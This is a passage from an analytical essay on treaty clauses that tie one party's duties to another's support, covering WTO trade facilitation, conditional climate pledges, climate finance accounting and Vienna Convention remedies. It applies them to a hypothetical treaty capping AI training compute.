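The Trade Facilitation Agreement is about getting goods through customs faster. Its first twelve articles require members to do things such as publish their import rules and set up a "single window", where traders submit all their documents at once. Rich members had to comply from the start. Section II, reproduced in the WTO's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*, lets developing countries sort the provisions into three categories:

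- Category A provisions apply from the agreement's entry into force, or up to a year later for the least developed countries, a group of the poorest states.
- Category B provisions apply from a later date that the country sets.
- Category C provisions also apply from a later date, but the country needs outside help to carry them out.

Each country makes this choice itself, and other members have no veto under the text. For Category C, it must then tell the committee overseeing the agreement what help it needs. The country and its donors report on their arrangements and progress, and the country names a definitive date for implementation, which becomes part of the agreement. If it can't choose a date because donor support is lacking, it can ask the committee for more time. If it lets the deadline pass without asking, it must implement the provision within a year.

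The central rule, in Article 13(2), is that if a developing country still lacks the capacity to carry out a provision, implementation "will not be required until implementation capacity has been acquired". Unlike the environmental clauses, this is a legal condition, and its trigger is the country's lack of capacity. The country does not have to show that a donor broke a promise, which would be hard anyway because donors only "agree to facilitate" assistance on mutually agreed terms.

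If a developing country has promised a single window by 31 December 2026 and its donor pulls out, it should notify the committee by 2 September, at least 120 days ahead, giving its reasons and a new date. It automatically gets an extension of up to 18 months, which would run to the end of June 2028. A least developed country need give only 90 days' notice and can take up to three years. A longer first extension, or any second one, needs the committee's approval. The committee must give the request "sympathetic consideration" and may take delays in obtaining aid into account.

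A country that followed these steps but did not get its extension can declare that it still cannot comply. The committee must then set up a group of five independent experts within 60 days, and the group has another 120 days to make a recommendation. Other members cannot bring a WTO case against the country over the issue until the committee has met to consider that recommendation. For a least developed country, this protection lasts until the committee decides or until 24 months after that meeting, whichever comes first.

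The text is less clear about a country that lacks capacity but missed the deadline for notice. It could rely on Article 13(2) directly, arguing that it still lacks capacity despite missing the deadline. A complaining member would point to Article 13(4), under which the general principles apply "through the provisions set out in Section II", including the deadlines. The complaining member probably has the better argument, because the expert group is open only to countries that completed the earlier steps.

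Members also cannot bring a case against a least developed country over a Category B or C provision until eight years after it implements that provision. The shorter grace periods for Category A ended in 2019 for developing countries and in 2023 for least developed countries. These protections matter because WTO rulings can lead to trade retaliation, although that threat has weakened since the organisation's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019.

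### What countries and donors have done with it

By February 2026, 162 of the WTO's 166 members had ratified the agreement, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of trade facilitation agreement*. Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of trade facilitation agreement* reports that members' commitments to implement stood at 89 per cent of the agreement's provisions in June. In February, the figure had been 87.4 per cent for all members and 83.7 per cent for developing and least developed ones. These percentages may overstate progress because the WTO (2026) database behind them relies entirely on members' own reports, so they show which commitments have come due but not how many customs offices have changed their practice.

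Category C is still in wide use. The WTO's *Update on ratifications and notifications* (2026) counted 1,144 measures from 97 members in June. All 97 have set definitive dates, according to the WTO's *Matrix of Notifications Presented under the Trade Facilitation Agreement (TFA)*. Some dates are far off, such as Samoa's, which run to December 2040. A WTO (2025) list shows 54 members with 240 Category C measures due in 2026 and 2027.

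Countries could have used their freedom to choose dates to put off reform indefinitely, and the evidence on whether they did is mixed. They have carried out 79 Category C measures ahead of schedule, which suggests that some either worked faster than they expected or had given themselves plenty of time. But 52 members have asked for extensions covering 386 measures, and about three-quarters of the requests made by February concerned Category C.

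Of the 364 requests in the June update's breakdown, 270 were on time and 94 were late. The committee approved 28 of the late requests but not the other 66. The WTO had reported the same problem in its first review of the agreement in 2021, when members could not reach consensus on late requests. So a government with a weak trade ministry can lose its extension by filing late, even if it has a good reason for needing more time.

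The June update lists no declarations of inability and no expert groups, though some countries may have used the procedure. It would be unsurprising if they rarely needed it, because they set their own dates and get their first short extension automatically if they ask in time.

The agreement has been less successful at getting help to the countries that asked for it. By June 2026, members had reported donor arrangements for 298 of the 1,144 measures and had carried out 33 with their own resources. Another 153 had no donor, and the WTO did not know the status of the remaining 660, more than half of the total. Donors are partly to blame for the missing information, since the 2021 review found that none had filed the required reports on their arrangements and progress.

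Money has been available, but not necessarily for the needs that countries listed. TFAF, the WTO facility that helps poorer members find support, reports in *Existing Gaps in Technical Assistance with Regard to Implementation of the TFA* (2024) that donors provided $843 million between 2018 and 2023. The report found few programmes designed around Category C, so customs reforms had to compete with other trade projects. Cabo Verde, Chad, Guyana and Nicaragua had listed Category C measures, but the report found no assistance programme for any of them, while Indonesia had listed none and had eight programmes. These counts omit development-bank loans and some other aid, so they understate the total, but they suggest that a country's list has little influence on where the money goes. The facility also makes small grants, and TFAF (2026) lists six for carrying out projects since 2024.

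Category C therefore protects poorer countries from duties they cannot yet perform, but puts little pressure on donors. A slow customs office in Chad does little harm to a donor government. Under the invented AI treaty, a delay would affect the leading powers more, because an excluded state whose training cap had not yet taken effect could build the systems they wanted to prevent. That would give them a stronger reason to deliver the promised computing time, but also a strong reason to refuse the clause.

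### Newer treaties have mostly avoided the link

The environmental wording had begun to weaken well before 2023. In the 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury, the effectiveness of developing countries' implementation "will be related to" the finance article, whereas earlier treaties used "will depend on". One option in *Draft Agreement 9 Dec 2015* (2015), a text from the last days of the Paris climate talks, still recognised that developing countries' efforts "will depend on the extent of support they receive". The final Paris Agreement instead recognises that more support will allow developing countries to be more ambitious. Many of them have since included support as a condition in their national pledges.

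The high-seas biodiversity agreement, adopted in June 2023 and in force since January 2026, lacks the kind of general clause that makes duties depend on support in older treaties. It does have a more precise support duty. Developed parties must make annual payments to a special fund on top of their share of the agreement's regular budget, at first equal to half of that share. Developing countries can check whether a party has paid this amount, which they couldn't do with a promise of "adequate" finance. Non-payment still wouldn't suspend developing countries' duties, and the agreement's compliance committee is meant to help parties rather than punish them.

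The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, also lacks a general conditionality clause. Its closest equivalent is a system for exchanging dangerous pathogens for medical products. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences and, "on an equal footing", receive a fair share of the benefits. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as donations. The Assembly left the details to an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex.

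"Equal footing" suggests that neither side's promise is secondary, but it does not establish that a country may withhold a sample because an earlier vaccine delivery was late. Only an express rule in the annex could settle that. Such a rule would be dangerous if too broad, since a country that held back a new virus would endanger everyone, including other countries still waiting for vaccines. The remedy might work better in contracts with manufacturers, because a company that failed to deliver could lose access to samples while public health agencies kept theirs.

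In the plastics treaty talks, several developing countries have asked for their duties to depend on finance. The August 2025 session in Geneva ended without an agreed text, so the request did not become law there. Donors have probably become more reluctant to accept such wording as some developing countries, above all China, have become major industrial powers. But the high-seas agreement gives developing countries a payment they can measure, which may be more useful to them than a clause linking duties to support that nobody has managed to enforce.

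| Provision | Trigger | Who judges | Consequence | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention, Article 4(7) | Weak performance by developed countries on finance or technology | Nobody named | None stated | Cited in a 2001 decision on capacity building |
| Biodiversity convention, Article 20(4) | Same as above | Nobody named | None stated | Argument in funding talks |
| Stockholm Convention, Article 13(4) | Same, plus weak technical assistance | Nobody named; compliance procedures since 2023 | None stated | Argument in funding talks |
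| Trade Facilitation Agreement, Section II | Country lacks capacity for a Category C provision | The country first, then the committee, advised by experts | Duty postponed; temporary protection from WTO cases | Extension requests for 386 measures; no expert group listed in June 2026 |
| High-seas agreement (2023) | No general link | Not applicable | Developed parties still owe fixed payments to a fund | None |
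| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | No general link; pathogens and benefits "on an equal footing" | Left to the annex | Left to the annex | None |
| Plastics talks | Proposed link to finance | Not agreed | Not agreed | None |

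## What happens to conditional climate pledges when the money falls short?

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate target in a document called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and every five years it must file a new NDC that goes further than the last. Many developing countries include both an unconditional target, which the country will meet alone, and a more ambitious conditional target, which it will meet only if it receives money, technology or training from abroad.

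The disadvantaged party therefore writes the condition itself, without needing anyone's consent. But the donors have not agreed to it, so they can dispute the amount and deny that they owe it. Article 9 of the Paris Agreement requires developed countries to provide finance but doesn't set a total or each country's share, and Article 4(7) of the climate convention similarly leaves these open.

The Paris Agreement requires each party to prepare and maintain a nationally determined contribution (NDC) and to take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, but it doesn't require the party to meet the target. The International Court of Justice held in 2025 that this duty calls for a serious effort. A country that makes that effort and still misses its target has not broken the agreement, and it is even less at fault if the target was conditional and the money never came. It doesn't have to give notice,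 as an Article 5 party would under the Montreal Protocol, and nobody has to make a finding of failure.

Two-level targets could also work in an AI treaty. An excluded state might promise never to train a model above 10^25 operations, and to stay below 10^24 in any year when it received the computing time it was promised. A missed delivery would return it to the higher cap instead of removing the limit. The leading powers would accept this only if they could tolerate that state training up to the higher cap.

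### Ethiopia's two targets

Ethiopia's 2021 NDC projected that the country would emit 403.5 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030 without new policies. The government promised to cut that by 14 per cent on its own, to about 347 million tonnes, and by 68.8 per cent with international support, to about 126 million. Four-fifths of the full reduction was conditional on that support. The government put the cost at $316 billion over the decade and offered to pay a fifth. The remaining $252.8 billion, or about $25 billion a year, was to come from abroad.

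Support on that scale did not arrive. Low-income countries received 7 per cent of the $136.7 billion in climate finance that developed countries reported for 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. That is about $9.6 billion, shared among Ethiopia and some two dozen other countries, and it is less than 40 per cent of what Ethiopia alone asked for that year.

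Donors could fairly question Ethiopia's figures, though. The yearly request equaled more than a fifth of the country's economic output in 2021. The government also wrote the projection against which it measures its cuts, and a higher projection makes the same policies look more ambitious. No body like the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee approves the cost estimates in an NDC.

### How many pledges have conditions, and how many have a price

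Pauw, Castro, Pickering and Bhasin read all 168 first-round NDCs for *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement* (2020). More than 130 were at least partly conditional on finance, technology transfer or help with building capacity. The conditions were often poorly defined. The researchers also concluded that the conditional parts would cost more than the $100 billion a year donors had promised, even if all of that money went to them.

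Countries attach conditions to their pledges more often than they put a cost on their needs. In 2021 the climate convention's Standing Committee on Finance examined NDCs from 153 parties and found 4,274 needs. Countries had costed 1,782 of them, in only 78 NDCs. The costed needs came to nearly $6 trillion up to 2030, and for 89 per cent of that sum the NDCs did not specify whether the money should come from home or abroad.

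About half of the countries in the 2021 review gave no cost figure, though the proportion may have changed because most countries have since filed new NDCs. If a country without a figure receives $2 billion, neither it nor its donors can show whether the condition has been met. To hold donors to its condition, a country would at least have to state a sum, a date and the share it expected from abroad.

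### What the conditional parts would add

The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that countries would cut this by 5–8 per cent by 2030 and 11–15 per cent by 2035 if they carried out their new NDCs in full, according to its October 2026 summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). In UNEP's earlier reports, the low end of the range left out the conditional parts of the NDCs and the high end included them. If the same is true here, the conditional parts are worth about 1.8 billion tonnes a year in 2030 and 2.3 billion in 2035.

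Two other estimates are close to this. UNEP's 2025 report put the conditional parts at about two billion tonnes for 2030, according to the Mail & Guardian. The climate convention's secretariat expects emissions to be 6 per cent below 2019 levels by 2035 without the conditional parts and 9 per cent below with them, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026).

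Paying for the existing conditional targets would deliver only a small part of the cuts that UNEP considers necessary. Keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as is still possible requires a 45 per cent cut by 2035. Even if every conditional target were met, emissions that year would be 16 billion tonnes too high. Reliable finance might have persuaded countries to offer more in the first place, but these estimates cannot measure that.

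Meeting the conditional pledges also has only a small effect on projected temperature. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries carried out their NDCs, with the lower figure including the conditional parts. The 2026 report gives 2.6°C for the NDCs and 2.8°C for current policies, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Part of the change comes from the United States leaving the Paris Agreement in January 2026, which is unrelated to support for developing countries. UNEP removed the US pledge from its calculation, which it had estimated would add about 0.1°C.

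A separate research project, Climate Action Tracker, finds an even smaller difference between promises and current policy. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. Some targets require no new effort because they allow more emissions than the country is already on course to produce. In those cases, the project uses the lower emissions figure.

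### The $100 billion goal and how to count it

At Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. They also attached a condition, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks the money, still describes as "in the context of meaningful mitigation action and transparency on implementation". Each side had linked its promise to the other's conduct, but neither had specified how to judge whether the other had met the condition.

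By their own count, donors missed the 2020 deadline for the $100 billion goal. They reported $83.3 billion for 2020 and $89.6 billion for 2021, according to Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026) in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a study for the charity Oxfam. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) gives totals of $115.9 billion for 2022, $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024. Donors therefore met the goal two years late. The OECD could not confirm this until May 2024, because the data take about two years to compile.

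The 2024 total consists of $57.7 billion through development banks and other international bodies, $43.9 billion directly from governments, $30.5 billion in private investment that public money helped to attract, and $4.6 billion in export credits. Most critics accept that the donors reported these sums, but dispute what they are worth and whether the money was actually paid.

Kowalzig and colleagues object mainly to counting loans at face value, since borrowers have to pay them back. They instead count the grant equivalent, the part of a loan that the lender in effect gives away. They also discount projects in which climate is a secondary aim, counting as little as 30 per cent of the amount. Suppose a donor lends $100 million for a road with some flood protection, on terms that make the repayments worth $80 million today. The grant equivalent is $20 million, and Oxfam's low estimate would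 count $6 million of that. This method puts donors' real effort in 2024 at between $32.5 billion and $44.5 billion.

Official data mostly record commitments, so *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026) matched each commitment to later payments. It traced $60.4 billion for 2024, against $101.6 billion in reported public finance. Part of the gap arises because donors committed $29.2 billion more than they disbursed that year. About half of that will probably still be paid, since projects take years to build, so the gap overstates the broken promises. Another $11.9 billion did not appear in the donors' own project records. Four development banks publish no data on project payments, which may also lower the traced total.

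| What the figure counts | 2024 total | Above $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Public finance, export credits and private investment (OECD) | $136.7 billion | Yes |
| Public finance only (Rivera and colleagues, from OECD data) | $101.6 billion | Barely |
| Public payments traced to projects (Rivera and colleagues) | $60.4 billion | No |
| Donors' financial effort (Kowalzig and colleagues) | $32.5–44.5 billion | No |

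The OECD has the better case on the narrow question of whether donors met the goal from 2022. They promised to "mobilise" money from public and private sources, and the promise did not exclude loans. Kowalzig and colleagues themselves accept that the reported figures are consistent with how developed countries agreed to measure progress. Their estimate is more useful for judging how much donors gave up than how much borrowers benefited, because a loan that costs the lender nothing can still be much cheaper than one a poor country could get from a commercial bank.

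Developing countries object to more than the totals. Sehr Raheja of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research group in Delhi, told Down To Earth that the two-year delay had undermined trust and that the dominance of loans deepened the concern. Donors could satisfy the wording of the goal with loans that many governments did not regard as help. The drafters made this minimal performance possible by not defining how to count the money.

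### The next goal, and the conference in Antalya

In November 2024 governments agreed on a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". Developing countries had put their needs at $600 billion a year or more, and India and several others called the goal "too little, too late", according to Hindustan Times' *Far from meeting developing nations’ needs*. The decision also calls on "all actors" to help raise finance to $1.3 trillion a year, but it doesn't assign a share of that to any particular government.

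The goal is also easier to reach than it looks. All climate lending by the multilateral development banks will count towards it, whereas the $100 billion goal counted only the share attributable to developed countries. Kowalzig and colleagues note that the decision does not settle how much developed countries must provide to be "taking the lead", or whether voluntary contributions from developing countries count. If the total reached only $250 billion in 2035, developed countries could say that they had led and that others had done too little.

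Early signs for climate finance are poor. Only five countries have announced new multi-year pledges of public finance, and the United Kingdom is the only major donor among them, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). These pledges total $11.7 billion a year, compared with about $40 billion a year recently. Germany, France and Japan have yet to set out their plans, so the total could recover. The United States is not expected to pledge anything. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement ended its duty to provide finance under Article 9, but developing countries that remain in the agreement must still prepare and pursue their own NDCs.

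Rivera and colleagues found that 64 per cent of the finance that governments gave directly in 2024 came from countries that have since cut their aid budgets or plan to do so. Official figures for 2025 will not be available before 2027.

The annual UN climate conference met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 and ended two days late without an overall political agreement. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Governments also did not settle a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change.

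Countries at COP31 adopted rules for a two-year work programme on finance, which covers developed countries' duties under Article 9. The programme invites written comments by 28 February 2027 and has reviews in November 2027 and November 2028, but it adds no money, Libnanews' *COP31* reports. *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that countries could not agree on guidance about the features of NDCs. Such guidance might have included a request that countries put a price on the conditions in their pledges. The item moves to the next conference, which Ethiopia will host in November 2027.

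### What countries did when the support fell short

No developing country is known to have withdrawn its NDC because finance was late. Withdrawing would gain it little, since a conditional target doesn't apply until the support arrives. Governments also kept filing, submitting 127 new NDCs covering 154 parties between January 2024 and August 2026, according to Business Standard.

Countries have formally withdrawn conditional pledges outside the NDCs, in deals with a stated price. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half the oil's value. By August 2013 it had received roughly $13 million. President Rafael Correa ended the offer and blamed the rest of the world, and drilling began in 2016. Ecuadorians voted in a 2023 referendum to stop the drilling.

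In 2010, Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion for slowing deforestation. Indonesia terminated the agreement in September 2021 because Norway had not made a payment for reductions already achieved. But it said that its climate commitments would continue, and it kept its ban on new permits to clear primary forest. The two governments signed a new agreement a year later, and Norway paid.

Both countries could point to a specific sum, and Indonesia could name the government that owed it. A country with a conditional NDC usually has no specific sum to point to and no particular government that owes it. The two cases suggest that states are more willing to act on a missed payment when they can identify it, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

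In the UN talks, developing countries have used the shortfall mainly as a reason to refuse further commitments. They argue that they cannot agree to more ambitious deals unless the major economies deliver the promised finance, according to The Straits Times' *Wealthy countries' climate finance hit record high in 2024, OECD says*. This is good evidence of their negotiating position but weaker evidence that a lack of money held them back, since a government with other reasons to avoid a commitment, such as oil revenue, could make the same argument. In Antalya, many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance, according to Chatterjee and Kung, who write for an advocacy network critical of the EU's role.

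Some countries have gone ahead without the money, for reasons of their own. Pakistan's 2021 NDC made most of its target conditional on grants and put the cost of its energy transition at $101 billion. Grants on that scale did not arrive, yet in 2024 the country imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, largely because households and companies wanted to escape high electricity prices. That same year Ethiopia banned imports of petrol and diesel cars, which it could barely afford to fuel. Worldwide, solar and wind have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts made around the time of the Paris Agreement, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair. This suggests that falling prices achieved some of what the support was meant to achieve, though mostly in electricity. Cheap solar panels do not replace payments to farmers for leaving forests standing, and most of Ethiopia's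 planned cuts were in land use and forestry.

The global totals do not show the effect of finance on its own either. Reported finance rose by almost two-thirds between 2020 and 2024, yet Climate Action Tracker finds that collective climate action has stalled for five years. The extra money may have had little influence on national policy, or climate action might have been weaker without it. Most conditional targets are for 2030, and countries' progress reports covering that year are not due until the end of 2032. Until then, nobody can say how many countries missed their targets, and even those reports may not show whether a lack of money or a lack of effort was the cause.

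## Does general international law already let a state stop performing when the other side fails?

Suppose the invented AI treaty contains promises of both restraint and access but does not connect them. After the third-year shortfall, each excluded state has received 1.5 million accelerator-hours instead of 2.5 million, and one of them wants to train a model above the cap. Its lawyers would have to look for permission in general international law, which fills gaps in treaties.

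The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in January 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it. However, Articles 60 to 62, on breach, impossibility and changed circumstances, largely restate customary law, which also binds states outside the Convention. The International Court of Justice (1997) took this view in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube.

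### Suspending the treaty for material breach

Under Article 60, a state may respond only to a *material breach*, which means an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a breach of a provision essential to its purpose. The leading powers delivered 60 per cent of the hours, so they have not repudiated the treaty. The excluded state would therefore have to show that the delivery provision is essential. The leading powers would reply that the treaty exists to prevent dangerous AI and that the computing time was only an inducement to join. If the preamble named fair access as one of the treaty's aims, the excluded state would probably win this point.

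Whether a violation meets the definition depends on how important the provision is, not on how badly a state violated it. Read literally, the definition would cover a delivery that fell one hour short, so some lawyers would also require the violation itself to be serious. A 40 per cent shortfall would probably meet that requirement. The late model is a weaker ground for suspension, because the excluded states did get access to it, on day 300 instead of day 180.

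If a treaty has only two parties, a material breach by one lets the other suspend or end it. The invented treaty has 42 parties, which makes it harder to say who may respond. The parties other than the defaulting state can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. Suppose each leading power owed half of the hours, and one delivered its full 50 million while the other delivered only 10 million. The power that delivered in full would have to consent, which it is unlikely to do if it fears large models elsewhere.

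A party "specially affected" by the breach can act alone, but it can suspend the treaty only between itself and the defaulting state. The excluded state has a fair claim to this status, since the two leading powers owed it a definite share of the hours. They might answer that a shortage spread evenly over 40 states affected no state specially. Even if the excluded state won that argument, it could only withhold a fee or some data from the leading powers. It still could not exceed the cap, because training a model above it would also breach the state's duty to the other 39 excluded states.

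Any party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself if the treaty is the kind in which one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party". This would let the excluded state suspend its obligations to all the other parties. The standard example is disarmament, where one state's secret rearming removes the others' reason to hold back. Some lawyers have tried to apply the argument to nuclear powers that fail to disarm. The excluded state could argue that its treaty resembles arms control, so any material breach is enough. But late delivery of computing time gives no state a new reason to fear its neighbours. The argument would be much stronger if the treaty also capped the leading powers' training and one of them had secretly exceeded its limit.

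Article 60 makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties, such as the Geneva Conventions, that protect people. An army may not mistreat prisoners even if the enemy has done so. The training cap is probably outside the exception because it protects people only in the general way that most arms control does.

### Reciprocal, interdependent and integral duties

Article 60 roughly follows a classification by the British lawyer Gerald Fitzmaurice. He drafted rules on treaties in the late 1950s for the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that puts customary law into writing. He called a duty *reciprocal* if states exchange it in pairs, like landing rights, and *interdependent* if each party performs because all the others do, as in disarmament. An *integral* duty binds a state whatever the others do, so a state may not commit genocide even if another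 has.

The duty to deliver computing time is reciprocal, but the cap is harder to classify. A state that observes the cap mainly because its rivals do would call it interdependent. But if a single large training run could cause a catastrophe, as the treaty's supporters may believe, the cap looks integral, because a missed delivery doesn't make the run less dangerous.

Neither label helps the excluded state, because neither describes the cap as something given in exchange for the computing hours. Suspending the cap tit-for-tat would also affect the 39 other excluded states, which are short of computing time too. They could object even if they thought the leading powers were entirely to blame.

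However, the integral label has less legal force outside humanitarian law. Article 60 explicitly protects humanitarian provisions but doesn't mention environmental or safety rules. Negotiators who want the cap to survive every breach should write that into the treaty.

### Notice and delay

A state that relies on Article 60 must also follow the procedure in Articles 65 to 68 of the Convention. It has to tell the other parties in writing what it intends to do and why. They then have at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, the state can suspend by sending the other parties a formal document. It can revoke its notice at any time before the suspension takes effect, for example if the missing hours arrive.

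The leading powers would almost certainly object. All sides must then seek a peaceful settlement, such as through negotiation or arbitration. If they haven't settled within 12 months of the objection, any party to the dispute can ask the UN Secretary-General to begin conciliation. The conciliators have another year to report, and their report isn't binding. If the excluded state gave notice in January of the fourth year and the leading powers objected in March, the report could arrive in the middle of the sixth year. Conciliation may not even be available, because the United States is outside the Convention and China joined it with a reservation to the article on conciliation.

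In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary announced on 19 May 1992 that it would end the dam treaty on 25 May. Both governments accepted that the Convention's procedural articles generally reflect customary law. The International Court of Justice found the termination premature, mainly because Czechoslovakia had not yet broken the treaty. Czechoslovakia had started building works to divert the Danube but did not divert the water until October. An excluded state therefore couldn't suspend its cap in September over a shortfall it expected in December. By the same reasoning, the state could build a large data centre in advance without breaching a treaty that limits only training.

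A state that suspends performance without notice does not automatically lose its case, because Article 65 lets it give notice later, when another party accuses it of a violation. But under Article 45, a state may lose the right to suspend if it knows about the breach and behaves as though it accepts the situation. A government that took short deliveries for several years without protest would have a weak case for suspending.

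### The exceptio

An excluded state might prefer to argue that it need not perform while the other side withholds what it promised in exchange. Lawyers call this claimed principle the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, or *exceptio* for short. It comes from Roman law, under which a seller couldn't compel a buyer to pay unless the seller had delivered the goods or offered to. Its supporters say a state can invoke it against another state without a material breach or advance notice.

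The older authority is the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1937 judgment in *The Diversion of Water from the Meuse*, a dispute over canal water. An 1863 treaty between Belgium and the Netherlands provided for an intake at Maastricht to supply certain canals from the river Meuse. In 1931 the Netherlands opened a lock that let river water bypass this intake and enter one of the canals. Belgium opened a lock with the same effect in 1934. The Netherlands asked the Court to rule that Belgium was violating the treaty and order it to stop. The Court rejected the Dutch claim without relying on the exceptio.

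In *Opinion individuelle de M. Hudson*, Judge Hudson agreed with the result and added a reason. He thought that even if both locks violated the treaty, the Court should not help a state that was doing the same thing itself. He limited this principle to identical or reciprocal obligations and wanted courts to apply it very sparingly.

Hudson's principle would give the excluded state only a partial defence. Delivering computing time and refraining from training are not identical duties, so the state would first have to show that they were reciprocal. Even then, the principle would only prevent the claimant from winning, without making the defendant's conduct lawful. If the leading powers sued over a training run above the cap, a court might reject their claim. But the principle would not block the same claim from another excluded state that had kept to its own cap and owed no computing time.

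The Court could have settled the question in a case between Greece and what is now North Macedonia. Greece had promised in a 1995 agreement not to object if North Macedonia applied to join international organisations under a provisional name, but in 2008 it objected to North Macedonia joining NATO. When sued, Greece argued that North Macedonia's earlier breaches excused its objection under the exceptio, Article 60 or the rules on countermeasures.

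The International Court of Justice's *5 December 2011 Judgment* (2011) rejected all three defences. Greece could prove only one breach, an army regiment's use of a banned symbol, which had stopped in 2004. It also could not show that its objection four years later was a response to that use. The Court therefore saw no need to decide whether the exceptio is part of modern international law. To avoid Greece's mistake, an excluded state would have to link its training run to the missing hours when it began the run, not after someone sued.

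Simma (2011), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, criticised the Court for leaving the question open and declared the exceptio dead. He relied on Article 42 of the Convention, under which a state may suspend a treaty only as the treaty itself or the Convention allows. In his view, Article 60 had absorbed the older principle along with its procedural limits. He accepted that the principle was widespread in national law, but national courts can check for abuse, while often no court has jurisdiction between states. Forty years earlier he had wanted to keep a limited role for the exceptio in cases of minor breach, but he gave up that position because he came to doubt that reactions to minor breaches should escape Article 60's procedural conditions. He added that an injured state could still answer such breaches with countermeasures.

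Other scholars disagree. Xiouri (2019), in *The Exceptio Non Adimpleti Contractus in Public International Law*, argues that the exceptio is distinct from both Article 60 and countermeasures. *Reactions to Non-Performance of Treaties in International Law* (2012) gives it a limited role when the other side's failure to perform is lawful. That role could matter if an earthquake destroyed the leading powers' data centres and the law excused them from providing the promised access. The excluded state could not use Article 60 or countermeasures, because both require a breach, but it would still have received less than it bargained for.

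The International Law Commission twice considered writing a version of the principle into its rules on state responsibility. In 1984 Willem Riphagen proposed letting an injured state suspend duties that correspond to the one breached, and the Commission rejected this in 1992. In 1999 James Crawford proposed excusing a state if another state's breach had directly prevented it from complying. The Commission dropped that too, and in 2001 described the exceptio as a feature of certain mutual obligations instead of a general excuse, as Simma recounts. Both camps can cite this history, because the Commission refused to make the exceptio a general defence, but its description suggests that some treaty duties are by nature conditional on each other.

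Crawford's version would not have applied to the cap anyway, because a state can keep to the cap without receiving the promised computing time. It would apply to data-centre audits that an excluded state can't carry out because the leading powers never sent the equipment. A narrower and better-established rule covers such cases. A state cannot complain of another's failure if it unlawfully caused that failure, as the International Court of Justice repeated in 1997.

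A court could also find the condition in the treaty's own wording. In the case against Greece, the judge Greece had appointed for the case wrote in his dissent that Greece's promise not to object depended on its neighbour's duty to negotiate over the name (International Court of Justice, 2011). The other 15 judges found Greece in breach, which suggests that leaving such a condition to interpretation is risky.

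### Countermeasures

A *countermeasure* is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may commit to make another state stop or repair an earlier wrong. A state can take countermeasures against a breach too small for Article 60, and it need not wait three months. But if a court later decides that there was no earlier wrong or that the response was excessive, the state that took the countermeasure has itself broken the law.

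The Danube case illustrates the main limits. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build and run a joint system of dams. Hungary later stopped work on its share, and Czechoslovakia repeatedly asked it to resume. In October 1992 Czechoslovakia dammed the river on its own territory and sent 80 to 90 per cent of the water through a canal to its own power station. The International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary had acted wrongfully and that Czechoslovakia had directed its response at Hungary. But it found the diversion disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of a fair share of a common river. The Court did not decide whether the diversion met another condition, that a countermeasure must aim to restore compliance and therefore be reversible.

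A training run above the cap would be difficult to defend on these tests. Each excluded state is short by a million chip-hours, about what 114 chips provide in a year of nonstop use. That many H100s would cost roughly $3.6 million at 2025 prices. On the treaty's premise, the run endangers everyone, so it would be hard to call it commensurate with this loss. The state could stop training when the hours arrived, but any model it had already finished would still exist. It could delete the model, but other governments would struggle to check that no copies remained. The run would also violate the rights of other excluded states, which had done nothing wrong.

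The International Law Commission's 2001 articles also bar a state from using a countermeasure to set aside the ban on force, fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, or other norms that no treaty can override. The state must continue to respect diplomats' immunity and any dispute settlement procedure that binds both sides. A training cap is not among these protected duties, so the main objections to the run concern proportionality and harm to third states.

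A countermeasure works better when it affects only the state that caused the problem. After France blocked a Pan Am service to Paris in 1978, the United States planned to stop Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal found that the plan was not clearly disproportionate. An excluded state could stop paying the leading powers a fee, or withhold a benefit that it owes them under another treaty, and resume on the day the promised hours arrived. It would first have to ask them to deliver and, in the Commission's version of the rules, offer to negotiate.

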